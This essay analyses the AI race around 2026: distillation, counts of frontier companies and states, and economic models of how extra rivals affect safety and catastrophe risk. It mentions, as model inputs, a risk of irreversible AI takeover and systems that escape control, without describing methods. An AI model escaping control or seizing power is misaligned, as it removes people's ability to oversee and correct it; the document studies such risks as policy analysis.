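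scaling01 proposed a test. American companies block many answers about hacking and biological weapons, so a model that had learned mainly by distillation should be unusually weak in those fields. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* likewise suggested distillation as a possible reason for K3's poor hacking results. But GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the pattern. CAISI found it level with a December 2025 model in general and with a February 2026 model in hacking, so hacking was where it was *least* far behind. K3's weakness could equally come from Moonshot having put its effort into other skills.

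Anthropic says that if the United States and its allies stopped both distillation and Chinese access to American chips (through smuggling and foreign data centres), they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and wants stricter controls, so it has an interest in a high estimate. The estimate combines the two measures and doesn't isolate the effect of stopping distillation.

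Open weights give followers a legal shortcut. DeepSeek built some smaller versions of R1 by distillation, training Meta's open-weight Llama models on R1's outputs. Followers can keep building on other companies' models as long as somebody near the frontier publishes weights, even if every closed laboratory guards its own perfectly.

### Do followers depend on the leaders?

Only some of these sources of speed would disappear if the leaders stopped advancing. Arbel and Tokson think the followers depend heavily on the leaders, so that the faster America advances, the sooner China will have comparable systems, and vice versa. The best evidence for this is that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google all released reasoning models within about three months of o1. Cottier's estimate that GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind by six months also supports it. Chinese developers have at times been only four months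 behind, yet by the end of 2025 they had never taken the lead. That also seems to suggest dependence, since developers advancing independently might be expected to overtake occasionally, but a shortage of chips would explain it just as well.

The speed with which others imitated o1 can also be read as evidence that followers don't depend on the leader. DeepSeek released its first preview only ten weeks after OpenAI's, so it had probably begun the work before OpenAI released anything. When the public frontier stalled after GPT-4, the followers kept advancing, and Anthropic eventually passed it. Those followers were mostly rich and American or European, but nothing in the episode suggests that followers stop before catching up when the leader stands still.

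Moonshot AI's work on Kimi K3 is more recent evidence of independence. The company says changes to the model's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, its 2025 predecessor. An early version of K3 already does much of the company's work on chip code, so each Moonshot model can speed up the next one, whatever labs in California do.

Growth rates don't show whether the followers are copying the leaders or developing models independently. By scaling01's estimates, Z.ai has been gaining about 16 points a year on Epoch AI's index and Moonshot about 14, the same as OpenAI. Followers who copied everything would improve as fast as the leaders, but so would independent developers who read the same papers and bought similar chips.

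How much a follower depends on the leaders probably varies with how close it is to them. A follower months behind knows that the next level is possible, and it can keep learning from the leaders' existing models even if no better ones appear. Once it catches up, it has no stronger model to learn from and has to find the next method itself and pay for the research. If the leaders slowed down, followers would probably approach the current frontier at close to their present speed and slow down only when they reached it.

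## How many companies and states are at the frontier in 2026

In late 2026, two to ten companies in one or two states are at or near the frontier, depending on the rule used to count them. The count matters because a leader that slows down can lose its place only to a developer close enough to overtake it.

### Companies by compute

Epoch AI estimates how much compute the five largest American developers used in December 2025, including what they used to serve customers. (SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which SpaceX has bought.)

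| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range | Share | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 | 28.4% | 0.081 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 | 25.8% | 0.067 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 | 19.4% | 0.038 |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 | 16.3% | 0.026 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 | 10.0% | 0.010 |
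| Total | 6,127,000 | | | 0.222 |

One divided by 0.222 is 4.5, the effective number of players.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) shows that some of these estimates are much more reliable than others. OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its data centres use (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), and Epoch AI converts that into a number of chips using Nvidia's sales. The main evidence for Anthropic comes from a competitor, in a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI starts with the chips Google owns, worth about 5 million H100s. It estimates that 69 percent of them were running and, with a lot of guesswork, that DeepMind had 46 percent of those.

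The effective number, N, doesn't depend much on these guesses. If DeepMind is at the top of its range and the others are at their central estimates, N falls to 4.1. The most unequal fleets that the five ranges allow give an N of 3.6, and the most equal give 4.9. Both extremes are unlikely, because several estimates would have to be wrong in particular directions at once. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including that compute could raise OpenAI's total by a quarter, which would lower N to 4.3.

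For December 2024, the central estimates are 420,000 for Google DeepMind, 384,000 for OpenAI, 248,000 for Meta, 209,000 for Anthropic and 203,000 for xAI, which gives an N of 4.6. The combined size of the five fleets more than quadrupled over the following year, but their concentration stayed about the same. N can't be calculated for December 2023 because Epoch AI has a figure only for OpenAI (103,000).

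The biggest problem is that the dataset leaves out Chinese developers. Epoch AI (2026) says this is because it knows the American industry better, and that it would in principle include the leading Chinese laboratories. As an illustration, if six of them had 100,000 H100-equivalents each, the headcount would rise from five to eleven, but N only from 4.5 to 5.4.

### Companies by capability

The next table ranks developers by their best score on Epoch AI's index as of 1 September 2026. "Months behind" is the time since any released model first beat that score. The last column gives each developer's rank a few days later on the index from Artificial Analysis (2026), which named its top seven.

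| Developer | Country | Best model | Score | Months behind | Other index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 1 |
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3 | 2 |
| Moonshot AI | China | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 6 | 5 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 6 | 7 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 6 | |
| SpaceXAI | US | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 7 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | China | V4 Pro (August) | 155.2 | 7 | |
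| Meta | US | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 7 | 3 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9 | 6 |
| Thinking Machines | US | Inkling-Small | 150.2 | 11 | |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax-M3 | 147.8 | 13 | |
| Nvidia | US | Nemotron 3 Ultra | 143.1 | 17 | |
| Mistral AI | France | Mistral Medium 3.5 | 142.5 | 20 | |

Under the rule used above for 2023 and 2024, two developers were within three months of the frontier, five within six months and ten within twelve.

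The count of two is fairly reliable because the third-placed developer was more than four points behind OpenAI. The count of five is unreliable because SpaceXAI missed the six-month cutoff by 0.07 points and DeepSeek and Meta missed it by just over one, while the 90 percent interval for Grok 4.6 is almost four points wide. Six developers were so close together that "five to eight" is a better answer.

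A fixed cutoff can exaggerate how fast the field changes. According to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), the number of companies with a model above 50 on its index rose from two in early June to six by 17 July. Meta and Z.ai each scored 51, so the July count would have been four with a cutoff of 52, and three with a cutoff of 55. The change was still real, because Anthropic's lead over the next company also shrank from four points to one.

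The two indexes have the same top two companies but rank the others differently. Meta is eighth on Epoch AI's index and third on the other, while Google is fourth on Epoch AI's and seventh on the other. Google's top-scoring model in September was from Flash, its line of smaller models, and it released its Gemini 4 models later. On a test of professional spreadsheet work in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Gemini 4 Argon scored 38 percent, against 30 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 23 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This is only one test, from a company that sells training data to AI developers, but Google was probably closer to the front by December than the table shows.

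Thinking Machines, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, barely makes the twelve-month count and probably shouldn't be included. In October its two models scored 25 and 26 on the Artificial Analysis index, while the top five entries scored between 54 and 58, according to FutureSearch. Z.ai may deserve a higher place, at least for some purposes. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking.

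Very few companies have held first place. From September 2024 to September 2026, OpenAI had the top score 83 percent of the time, Anthropic 12 percent and Google 5 percent. If these are treated as shares, the effective number of leaders is 1.4. But the leads were short. Epoch AI found that the longest lead since GPT-4's year at the top was a little over three months, held by OpenAI's o1.

A company can rank very differently on compute and capability. At the end of 2025 Meta had the fourth-largest compute fleet, but its highest-scoring model was almost 16 months behind. Eight months later its best was seven months behind, and Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described both Meta and SpaceX as closing the gap on OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta's recovery suggests that a company with a huge fleet and a poor model should still count as a potential player. DeepSeek is the opposite case,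 with a good model and much less compute.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

These capability counts all use public results, but the leading companies have stronger models that they haven't released. If Anthropic and OpenAI each had private models three months ahead of their public ones, and nobody else did, every other developer would be three months further behind than the table shows. The six-month count would fall from five to two, and the twelve-month count from ten to eight, with Z.ai narrowly missing the twelve-month cutoff.

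As with the lags, holding models back affects the count only if leaders and followers do it for different lengths of time, and outsiders mostly can't see that difference.

Secrecy can also hide a player completely. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has released no models, papers or products, according to FutureSearch. It therefore counts as zero in any ranking, which may be wrong. Epoch AI only scores models with results from at least four benchmarks, so a system that its developer keeps private or tests in only one field has no score. Google announced its AI co-mathematician in May 2026 but didn't release it, and Epoch's database lists it without a score. The count for 2020 had the same problem with DeepMind's Gopher.

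### How separate the companies are

The five companies in the compute table do a lot of business with one another, so they are less independent than a headcount implies. Google has compute deals with all four of the others. It rents chips to Anthropic, made a cloud deal with OpenAI in 2025, and has a six-year contract with Meta worth $10 billion. Starting in October 2026, it is due to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 chips.

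SpaceX made a larger deal with Anthropic in May 2026. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data centre near Memphis, and part of the newer Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone has compute equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, almost a quarter of the total Anthropic was using five months earlier. A third customer, the startup Reflection AI, pays $150 million a month. Together these contracts are worth about $28 billion a year.

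Some of the companies are also linked by ownership. Google and Amazon have invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, and Google bought a stake in SpaceX in 2015, long before SpaceX bought xAI.

Treating Google DeepMind and Anthropic as a single player, an extreme way to allow for such ties, would lower N from 4.5 to 3.1. That surely goes too far, because they compete for the same customers and Anthropic also rents from Amazon, SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave. Links between companies would therefore have to be very strong to change the count much.

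The links probably matter more for the players' incentives. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team takes more risks the more it minds a rival's success. A company that owns part of its rival, or rents compute to it, minds less, which should make the race somewhat safer. But a company that rents out compute also earns more when its customers expand, so SpaceX and Google have a financial reason to dislike an agreement under which everyone uses less compute.

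Epoch AI notes that before SpaceX took it over, xAI was the only major company devoted just to AI that owned most of the compute it used. OpenAI and Anthropic would therefore almost disappear from a count based on who owns the compute, and Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle would be added. Those three could in principle switch off a customer's training run, but they would break a contract and lose a great deal of money.

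### Room for newcomers

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million of these were running, because chips take time to install, and concludes that the five leading developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. On the later estimates in the compute table, their share is 38 percent if 16 million were running and 51 percent if 12 million were.

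So there was enough compute elsewhere for at least three more fleets the size of OpenAI's, but most of it was already in use. Companies use AI chips to recommend videos and advertisements, generate images, study biology and run open-weight models, and a newcomer would have to outbid them. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause.

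Famous founders, at least, can also raise the money. FutureSearch lists two startups, AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence, that each raised more than $1 billion in their first large funding round without having released a model. Reflection AI has released one, but it was far behind both the closed models and the best open ones. FutureSearch's median forecast is that Reflection will reach the frontier in October 2031. AI systems produce FutureSearch's forecasts, so they deserve little weight, but the record since 2024 also suggests that new companies rarely get close to the frontier. Of the ten developers in the twelve-month count, only Thinking Machines was founded after 2023.

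Economists have reason to expect the number of companies at the frontier to fall. Developing a frontier model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs little, so large companies can spread the development cost over more customers. If the companies at the frontier together earn $120 billion a year before development costs, and each must spend $40 billion a year to stay there, only three can break even. A growing market doesn't necessarily support more companies, because the cost of staying at the frontier may grow just as fast. Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) identified such economies of scale and scope, and warned that they might lead to greater concentration despite the fierce competition at the time.

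AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* also predicted that compute use would concentrate in the leading companies. Epoch AI worked through an example in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute and their compute grows a third faster than the total. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. Anthropic's spending has fit that pattern so far, rising from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

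More developers were within six months of the frontier in September 2026 than at the end of 2025, even though OpenAI and Anthropic had been buying compute faster than the industry as a whole. For now, then, the concentration of compute is a poor guide to how many companies have a model near the frontier. That could change if the next improvements depend on compute that only two or three companies can afford.

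### How many states

Every model that set a record on Epoch AI's index from 2023 to September 2026 was American. The United States was the only state with a developer within three months of the frontier, but China had developers within six months. Of the ten developers within twelve months, six were American and four Chinese. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) likewise says that both countries have several organisations near the frontier.

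No third state is close. Mistral is the only developer outside the United States and China with a model from 2026 on the index, and it was 20 months behind. In July 2024, Mistral's best model was only three and a half months behind. Britain has a partial claim because DeepMind is based in London, but an American company owns DeepMind and supplies its chips.

The two states are much less equal in compute. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance in its dataset and China had 15 percent, which makes the effective number of states about 1.7. The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so these shares are rough.

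The gap in computing capacity is even wider between the largest individual sites. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. Epoch AI's other estimates for Colossus 2 suggest that Horinger has roughly 80,000 to 130,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as OpenAI used in total at the end of 2023. China could make up some of the difference with many smaller sites, and it has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more power for the same work.

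The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, which seems to have limited the size of Chinese training runs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4 Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than half of GPT-4's total three years earlier. It estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about fifty times as many as V4 Pro, though it marks that figure as speculative. Yet the first version of V4 Pro scored about two points higher than Grok 4, which was nine months older.

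The controls may not explain the whole difference. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, so they might buy fewer chips even without the controls. The controls have weakened China's position and might keep its developers from taking the lead, but China still counts as a state at the frontier, with four developers that have come within a year of the lead.

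### If governments can bind their companies

If each government could make its companies comply, the ten developers within twelve months of the frontier would become two parties, and an agreement would need much less trust. In the weakest-link game described earlier, a player among ten does better by cooperating only if it is about 93 percent confident that each of the other nine will cooperate. With two players, 50 percent confidence in the other is enough.

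It would also put all five fleets in the compute table under one government. If every American developer stopped at its September 2026 level and Chinese developers kept their pace, the first Chinese model would reach that level after about six months, judging by released models. The American government alone could therefore hold back the frontier for up to six months. A longer pause would need China to join, and one longer than about 20 months would need France too.

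These numbers probably overstate how far governments can be relied on to restrain AI development. A government can stop a company from training its next model, but it can't recall open weights that people have already downloaded. It would have to inspect many data centres, including some abroad, and it may not want to restrain companies it sees as a national asset.

Two governments may also be more hostile to each other than ten companies are. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, extra enmity can cancel out the benefit of fewer teams. Replacing companies with states could therefore make an agreement easier to reach, but make the race more dangerous if they don't reach one.

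### The count from 2020 to 2026

For 2020 to 2022, the table below counts companies that had clearly trained a model at GPT-3's level, whether or not they had released it. From 2023, it counts companies whose best released model was at least as good as the best one available three, six or twelve months earlier. States are the home countries of the parent companies of those in the GPT-3 count up to 2022 and in the twelve-month count after that. The last column is the effective number for the five American developers with the most compute.

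Most of the increase came in 2024. The number of companies within twelve months of the frontier fell slightly in 2025, although many more companies released models and Artificial Analysis' *State of AI* (2025) says that the field diversified significantly. (The three-month count at the end of 2025 was two, but Anthropic missed it by only 0.03 points, so it could easily have been three.) The companies on the twelve-month list changed more than their number did. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, Microsoft and Mistral dropped off the list, Meta dropped off and returned, and Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Thinking Machines joined.

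| Date | At GPT-3's level | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months | States | Effective number by compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2020 | 2 | | | | 1 | |
| End of 2021 | 4 | | | | 1 | |
| End of 2022 | 5 | | | | 1 | |
| End of 2023 | | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | |
| End of 2024 | | 1 | 6 | 9 | 3 | 4.6 |
| End of 2025 | | 2 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 4.5 |
| 1 September 2026 | | 2 | 5 | 10 | 2 | |

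## 2026: what new economic models say about adding a rival

The race models of the 2010s mostly implied that extra rivals make a race more dangerous. Most of the models economists developed in 2025 and 2026 imply the same, but in one of them every rival after the second makes developers more careful.

### The rules of Gan's model

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), presents the most explicit recent model. It covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses the best human experts in every field.

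1. Each lab has its own computing capacity, which doubles every six months. It spends 5 percent on safety research, chooses a fixed share for research on capability, and serves customers with the rest.
2. The more it spends on capability research, the sooner it gets through the takeoff period.
3. The danger rises with capability and falls with safety knowledge, which builds up over time. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends longer at that level.
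4. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what every lab has at stake.
5. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business worth B, and one lab also wins a prize worth Π (leadership of the market, say). Finishing a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds of the prize, relative to that rival, by about 2.5.

Gan measures danger as a hazard, the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs if none has occurred yet. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H means the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A hazard of one percent a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of about 11 percent.

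### What a lab demands before it slows down

The hurdle is the reduction in total hazard that a lab requires before it will slow down enough to finish one month later.

A month's delay hurts the lab in two ways. The lab gets its payoff a month later, which reduces the payoff's value by a fraction r, the monthly discount rate. The lab is also less likely to win the prize. When N labs are level, each has a 1/N chance of winning, and a month's delay reduces that chance by κ(N − 1)/N², where κ measures how much a head start matters. As a fraction of everything the lab expects to receive, this second loss is κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, Π/(Π + NB).

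The benefit of delay is a lower hazard. Let V be the reduction if every lab took an extra month. In the main version of the model each lab produces one Nth of the industry's hazard, so a lab that slows down alone gets only V/N. It accepts the delay if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

and multiplying both sides by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the hurdle. Its first term, Nr, is the lab's impatience, r, multiplied by N because the lab counts only its own part of the danger. The second term is the lab's incentive to win the race. If a common rule set the same pace for every lab, the hurdle would be just r, because some lab would win the prize whatever the pace and all of the hazard reduction would count.

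In Gan's example, r is 0.25 percent, κ is 0.075 and the prize is worth three times B. With three labs, π is one half. A lab that delays for a month loses 2.75 percent of its expected payoff: 0.25 percent from waiting and 2.5 percent from a lower chance of winning the prize. Since the lab counts only a third of the benefit, it requires a hazard reduction three times as large, about 8.3 percent, which is 33 times the reduction required under a common rule.

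| | Hurdle, percent a month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two labs | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four labs | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

A new lab raises the hurdle through both terms, because each lab takes into account a smaller part of the danger and has one more rival to take the prize from. The prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value, but not by enough to offset the increase. A fifth lab changes nothing, because with 5 percent of compute reserved for safety, four labs are already doing as much capability research as they can. The first rival does by far the most harm, as in the 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues.

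### Where the numbers come from

Gan describes the inputs as illustrative. Four of them come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of regulatory proposals published in August 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It assumes, "for the sake of example", three frontier companies, a takeoff lasting a year and a half, and a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, which regulation could reduce to about 40 percent. The figure of three labs is therefore an assumption, though it falls within the range of two to five that public models suggest.

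Gan also chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The table's row for three labs is therefore mostly an input, and only the differences between it and the other rows are results. Those differences are sensitive to κ. If a head start mattered half as much, three labs would spend 8 percent on research and face a 49 percent risk, which is slightly safer than two labs in the main example. If takeoff took a year or less at full speed and κ stayed the same, three labs would already be at the 95 percent limit, so adding a fourth could not make them go any faster.

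The hurdle also depends on the level of danger. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the hurdle for three labs falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent a month, which is about seven times the hurdle under a common rule. Below a risk of about 12 percent, no value of κ makes three labs settle at half their compute, because impatience alone makes them go faster than that. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10 percent, which is below that level. But those estimates aren't conditional on a fast takeoff, and anyone who assumed one would presumably give a higher figure.

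### If each lab brings its own danger

The main version of Gan's model assumes that three labs working at a given pace are no more dangerous than two. Gan does this to isolate the effect on incentives, but the assumption is hard to believe about accidents, because a third lab has its own models and staff that could get something wrong.

Gan therefore tried a version in which each lab brings a fixed amount of hazard. A lab then takes into account the same part of the total danger however many rivals it has, so the first term of the hurdle stops growing. The contest term peaks at three labs and then declines, because each further rival leaves a lab a smaller chance of the prize to compete for. With the other inputs unchanged, the hurdle is 7.5 percent a month for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five, so adding a fourth and fifth lab makes every lab a little more careful.

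Additional labs still make the world more dangerous. Each lab faces the same hurdle whether there are two labs or five, so it chooses the same pace and runs the same hazard, but five labs produce two and a half times as much total hazard as two. Gan's other results imply a 51 to 60 percent chance of catastrophe with two labs and an 83 to 90 percent chance with five. Gan found that total risk rises with each added lab from one to five, but this is a calculation for these inputs, not a general proof.

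The number of labs would stop mattering if every lab published all its findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up everyone equally. The hurdle would then be r for any number of labs, the same as under a common rule. Actual publication falls well short of this, since labs release models late and keep some research private. What they do publish also reaches foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

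### Splitting the same resources among more firms

In Gan's model, a new lab arrives with its own chips. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, also considers the case where more firms share the same total resources. In that case, adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed, so artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives sooner and its arrival is more likely to end in disaster.

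Which assumption fits better probably depends on the timescale. Within a year, the supply of advanced chips is more or less fixed, so a newcomer has to outbid others for them. Over several years, a newcomer also brings in investors' money, which pays for additional chips to be made. The result is more credible because each lab becomes less careful under either assumption, at least in the main version of Gan's model.

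Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find a critical market size, below which a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In a larger market, competition reduces safety so much that achieving AGI has a negative expected value for the firm, yet firms keep racing. Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

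A small example shows how this can be rational. Suppose whoever builds AGI has a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster, which gives every firm a payoff of −2. A safe AGI gives its builder a payoff of 1 and the other firms 0. A firm's expected payoff is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5 if it builds AGI, and 0.5 × (−2) = −1 if a rival does. Every firm would prefer that nobody built it, which gives a payoff of 0, but each would rather build it than have a rival build it.

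More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the same critical number of firms, they also reduce the risk of disaster, because a firm that expects to gain from AGI spends part of the extra resources on making it safe. Above that number, they increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore raise the risk when there are few firms and lower it when there are many. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda favours combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain. The effect of adding a competitor also depends on who it is, since a cautious public project might make the race safer.

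Two players may be enough to produce a race that everyone expects to lose from. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players who each decide when to deploy AGI. If a disaster would harm both players equally whoever caused it, the harm counts the same whether a player deploys or waits, so it cancels out of the decision, and making the disaster worse doesn't deter anyone. This result depends on a strong assumption, that a player who waits is no safer than one who deploys. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down reduces the danger to itself, so the danger doesn't cancel out, and labs race less when it is greater.

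### A model in which two rivals are the worst number

A year earlier, Polborn (2025) had reached a very different conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In the model, each player decides how loosely to restrict its version of a new technology. A looser version is more powerful and more likely to win a contest, but if the loosest one passes some unknown threshold, everybody suffers a catastrophe. A lone developer is fairly careful, and two rivals are the most reckless. Beyond two, each additional rival makes the players more careful, or at least no less careful.

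Polborn gives two reasons why adding players can lower the risk of catastrophe. In a larger field, being slightly more reckless is less likely to decide who wins. But the main harm a player would suffer in a catastrophe stays the same, since "dead is dead, no matter how many other players die". In Polborn's example, the prize is worth a tenth as much as avoiding catastrophe, and loosening the restrictions by 1 percent more than a rival raises a player's odds of beating that rival by about a third. The chance of catastrophe comes out at 42 percent with two players, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten.

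This seems to contradict Gan, but part of the difference comes down to a single number. Let p be the value of the prize divided by what a player would lose in a catastrophe if it had no hope of the prize. In both models, the pull of the contest on one player is proportional to

(N − 1)p / (N² + Np),

which is largest when N = 1 + √(1 + p). Polborn assumes that p is at most 1, meaning that people care at least as much about surviving as about winning, and the pull is then strongest with two players. (When p is exactly 1, it is equally strong with three.) Gan's example has p equal to 3, so the pull peaks at three labs. For it to peak at six, the prize would have to be worth 24 times what the player could otherwise lose.

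So it matters what a lab's leaders fear. The value of p is low for a chief executive who thinks of a catastrophe as the death of everyone, including their own family, and higher for a board that thinks of it as the loss of a business. More rivals leave that board with less to lose.

The models also differ in how the dangers combine. Polborn's opening example is the worry in the 1940s that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. That danger depended on physics, so it was the same for every country, and only the largest explosion mattered. In a case like that, five careful developers are no more dangerous than one. If the danger from AI is similar, because some level of capability is uncontrollable for everyone, the assumption may be reasonable. But if the danger comes from separate mistakes at separate labs, it adds up across labs, as in Gan's second version.

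Polborn's result also describes only the best equilibrium. Maximum recklessness is always an equilibrium too, since restraint gains a player nothing when someone else has already taken the full risk. In weakest-link experiments by van Huyck and colleagues, large groups failed to reach the best equilibrium even though players had nothing to gain by defecting. A race with ten players might have a safer best equilibrium than a race with two and still be less likely to reach it.

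| Model | What an added firm brings | Each firm's caution | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan, main version | Its own compute, but no extra danger at a given pace | Falls, until labs reach the limit | Rises |
| Gan, fixed hazard per lab | Its own compute and its own danger | Falls up to three labs, then recovers slightly | Rises from one lab to five |
| *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* | Nothing, since the same resources are split more ways | Falls | Rises |
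| Polborn | One more contestant, with only the most reckless mattering | Rises after the second firm | Falls after the second firm |

### When firms wait for each other

In some markets, competition can make firms too slow to launch. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each launch an AI product immediately or test it privately first. If a firm launches an unsafe product, the product causes harm, and the firm pays for part of that harm and then withdraws the product. A firm that launches first keeps more than half of the market. The products are similar, so if one turns out to be unsafe, the other probably is too.

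Because of this resemblance, a firm can learn from its rival's launch without taking the risk itself. If private tests are poor, each firm may wait for the other to go first, so that fewer products come out early than would maximise the firms' joint profits. If the tests are good, a firm learns little by watching, and both may instead rush to get the larger share of the market.

More danger also makes these firms more cautious. Suppose tests are perfect, a safe product earns 1 in each period, an unsafe one costs its maker 1, the first to launch keeps 80 percent of the market, and the correlation between the two products' risks is 0.8. The paper's formulas then imply that if each product has a 52 percent chance of being unsafe, both firms launch immediately, although both would earn more by waiting. At 60 percent, each launches early only if it expects the other to. At 70 percent, both wait.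 This differs from Tan's result because a firm that stays out of the market avoids the loss.

The finding about slowness is weak evidence that competition makes AI safer. "Too slow" means too slow for the firms' profits. When an unsafe product would do enough damage to society, Choi and colleagues find that the best outcome is usually for neither firm to launch early, so waiting for each other does no harm. The finding also depends on firms being able to withdraw a dangerous product and learn from the episode. That is realistic for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but much less so for a system that escapes control. The model has at most two firms, so it can't show whether a third would lead to more waiting or more rushing.

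### Bargains that would be better for everyone

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *AI races*, an unpublished paper, that companies are unlikely to end up in a race to the bottom on safety. In his simple model with few assumptions, all parties would have better options than an equilibrium with very little safety. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of the problem, such as publishing their safety research.

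By Gan's numbers, such a bargain could nearly quadruple each lab's chance of winning the prize and surviving to enjoy it. Three racing labs have a 25 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe, so each has about an 8 percent chance of winning safely. If they drew lots and two dropped out, the remaining lab would have no reason to hurry and would run about a 6 percent risk of catastrophe. Each lab would therefore enter the draw with a 31 percent chance of winning safely.

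This is a good reason to doubt that a reckless race is inevitable. But the labs that lose the draw would be tempted to start again, and someone would have to stop them. Similarly, voluntary pledges fail in Gan's model because each lab gains by speeding up again. A draw among ten labs also requires all ten to agree, and each additional lab might refuse or cheat. Ord's argument therefore shows that a bargain exists, but not that the labs will reach it.

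*The AI race is not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the usual game-theoretic description of the race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise call the race between states to build superintelligence a trust dilemma, which resembles a Stag Hunt. If they are right, extra players do harm mainly by making trust harder, and verification could undo much of that harm. The example above, in which firms would rather build AGI than watch a rival do so, is also a trust dilemma, because each firm would hold back if it were sure that the others would.

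### Fewer labs and more concentrated power

If extra labs add risk, merging labs could reduce it, but would also give each remaining developer more power. A lone developer of the most capable AI might be able to dominate everyone else, a danger that none of these economic models includes. Gan counts only what the labs themselves stand to gain or lose, and treats a safe victory as equally good whoever wins.

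In Gan's main example, merging three racing labs into one lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 6 percent. Suppose that a lone lab that avoids catastrophe might then misuse its power in an equally bad way, and that three labs never would. By a rough calculation, the merger still reduces the total risk unless the chance of misuse is above 73 percent. If the risk with three labs is only 25 percent, the lone lab's risk is about 4 percent and the threshold falls to 22 percent. People who think catastrophe is fairly unlikely can therefore reasonably prefer several labs.

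Concentration also creates a more ordinary risk. Choi and colleagues point out that when banks, hospitals and other critical services all depend on a few AI models, one flaw can disrupt many of them at once.

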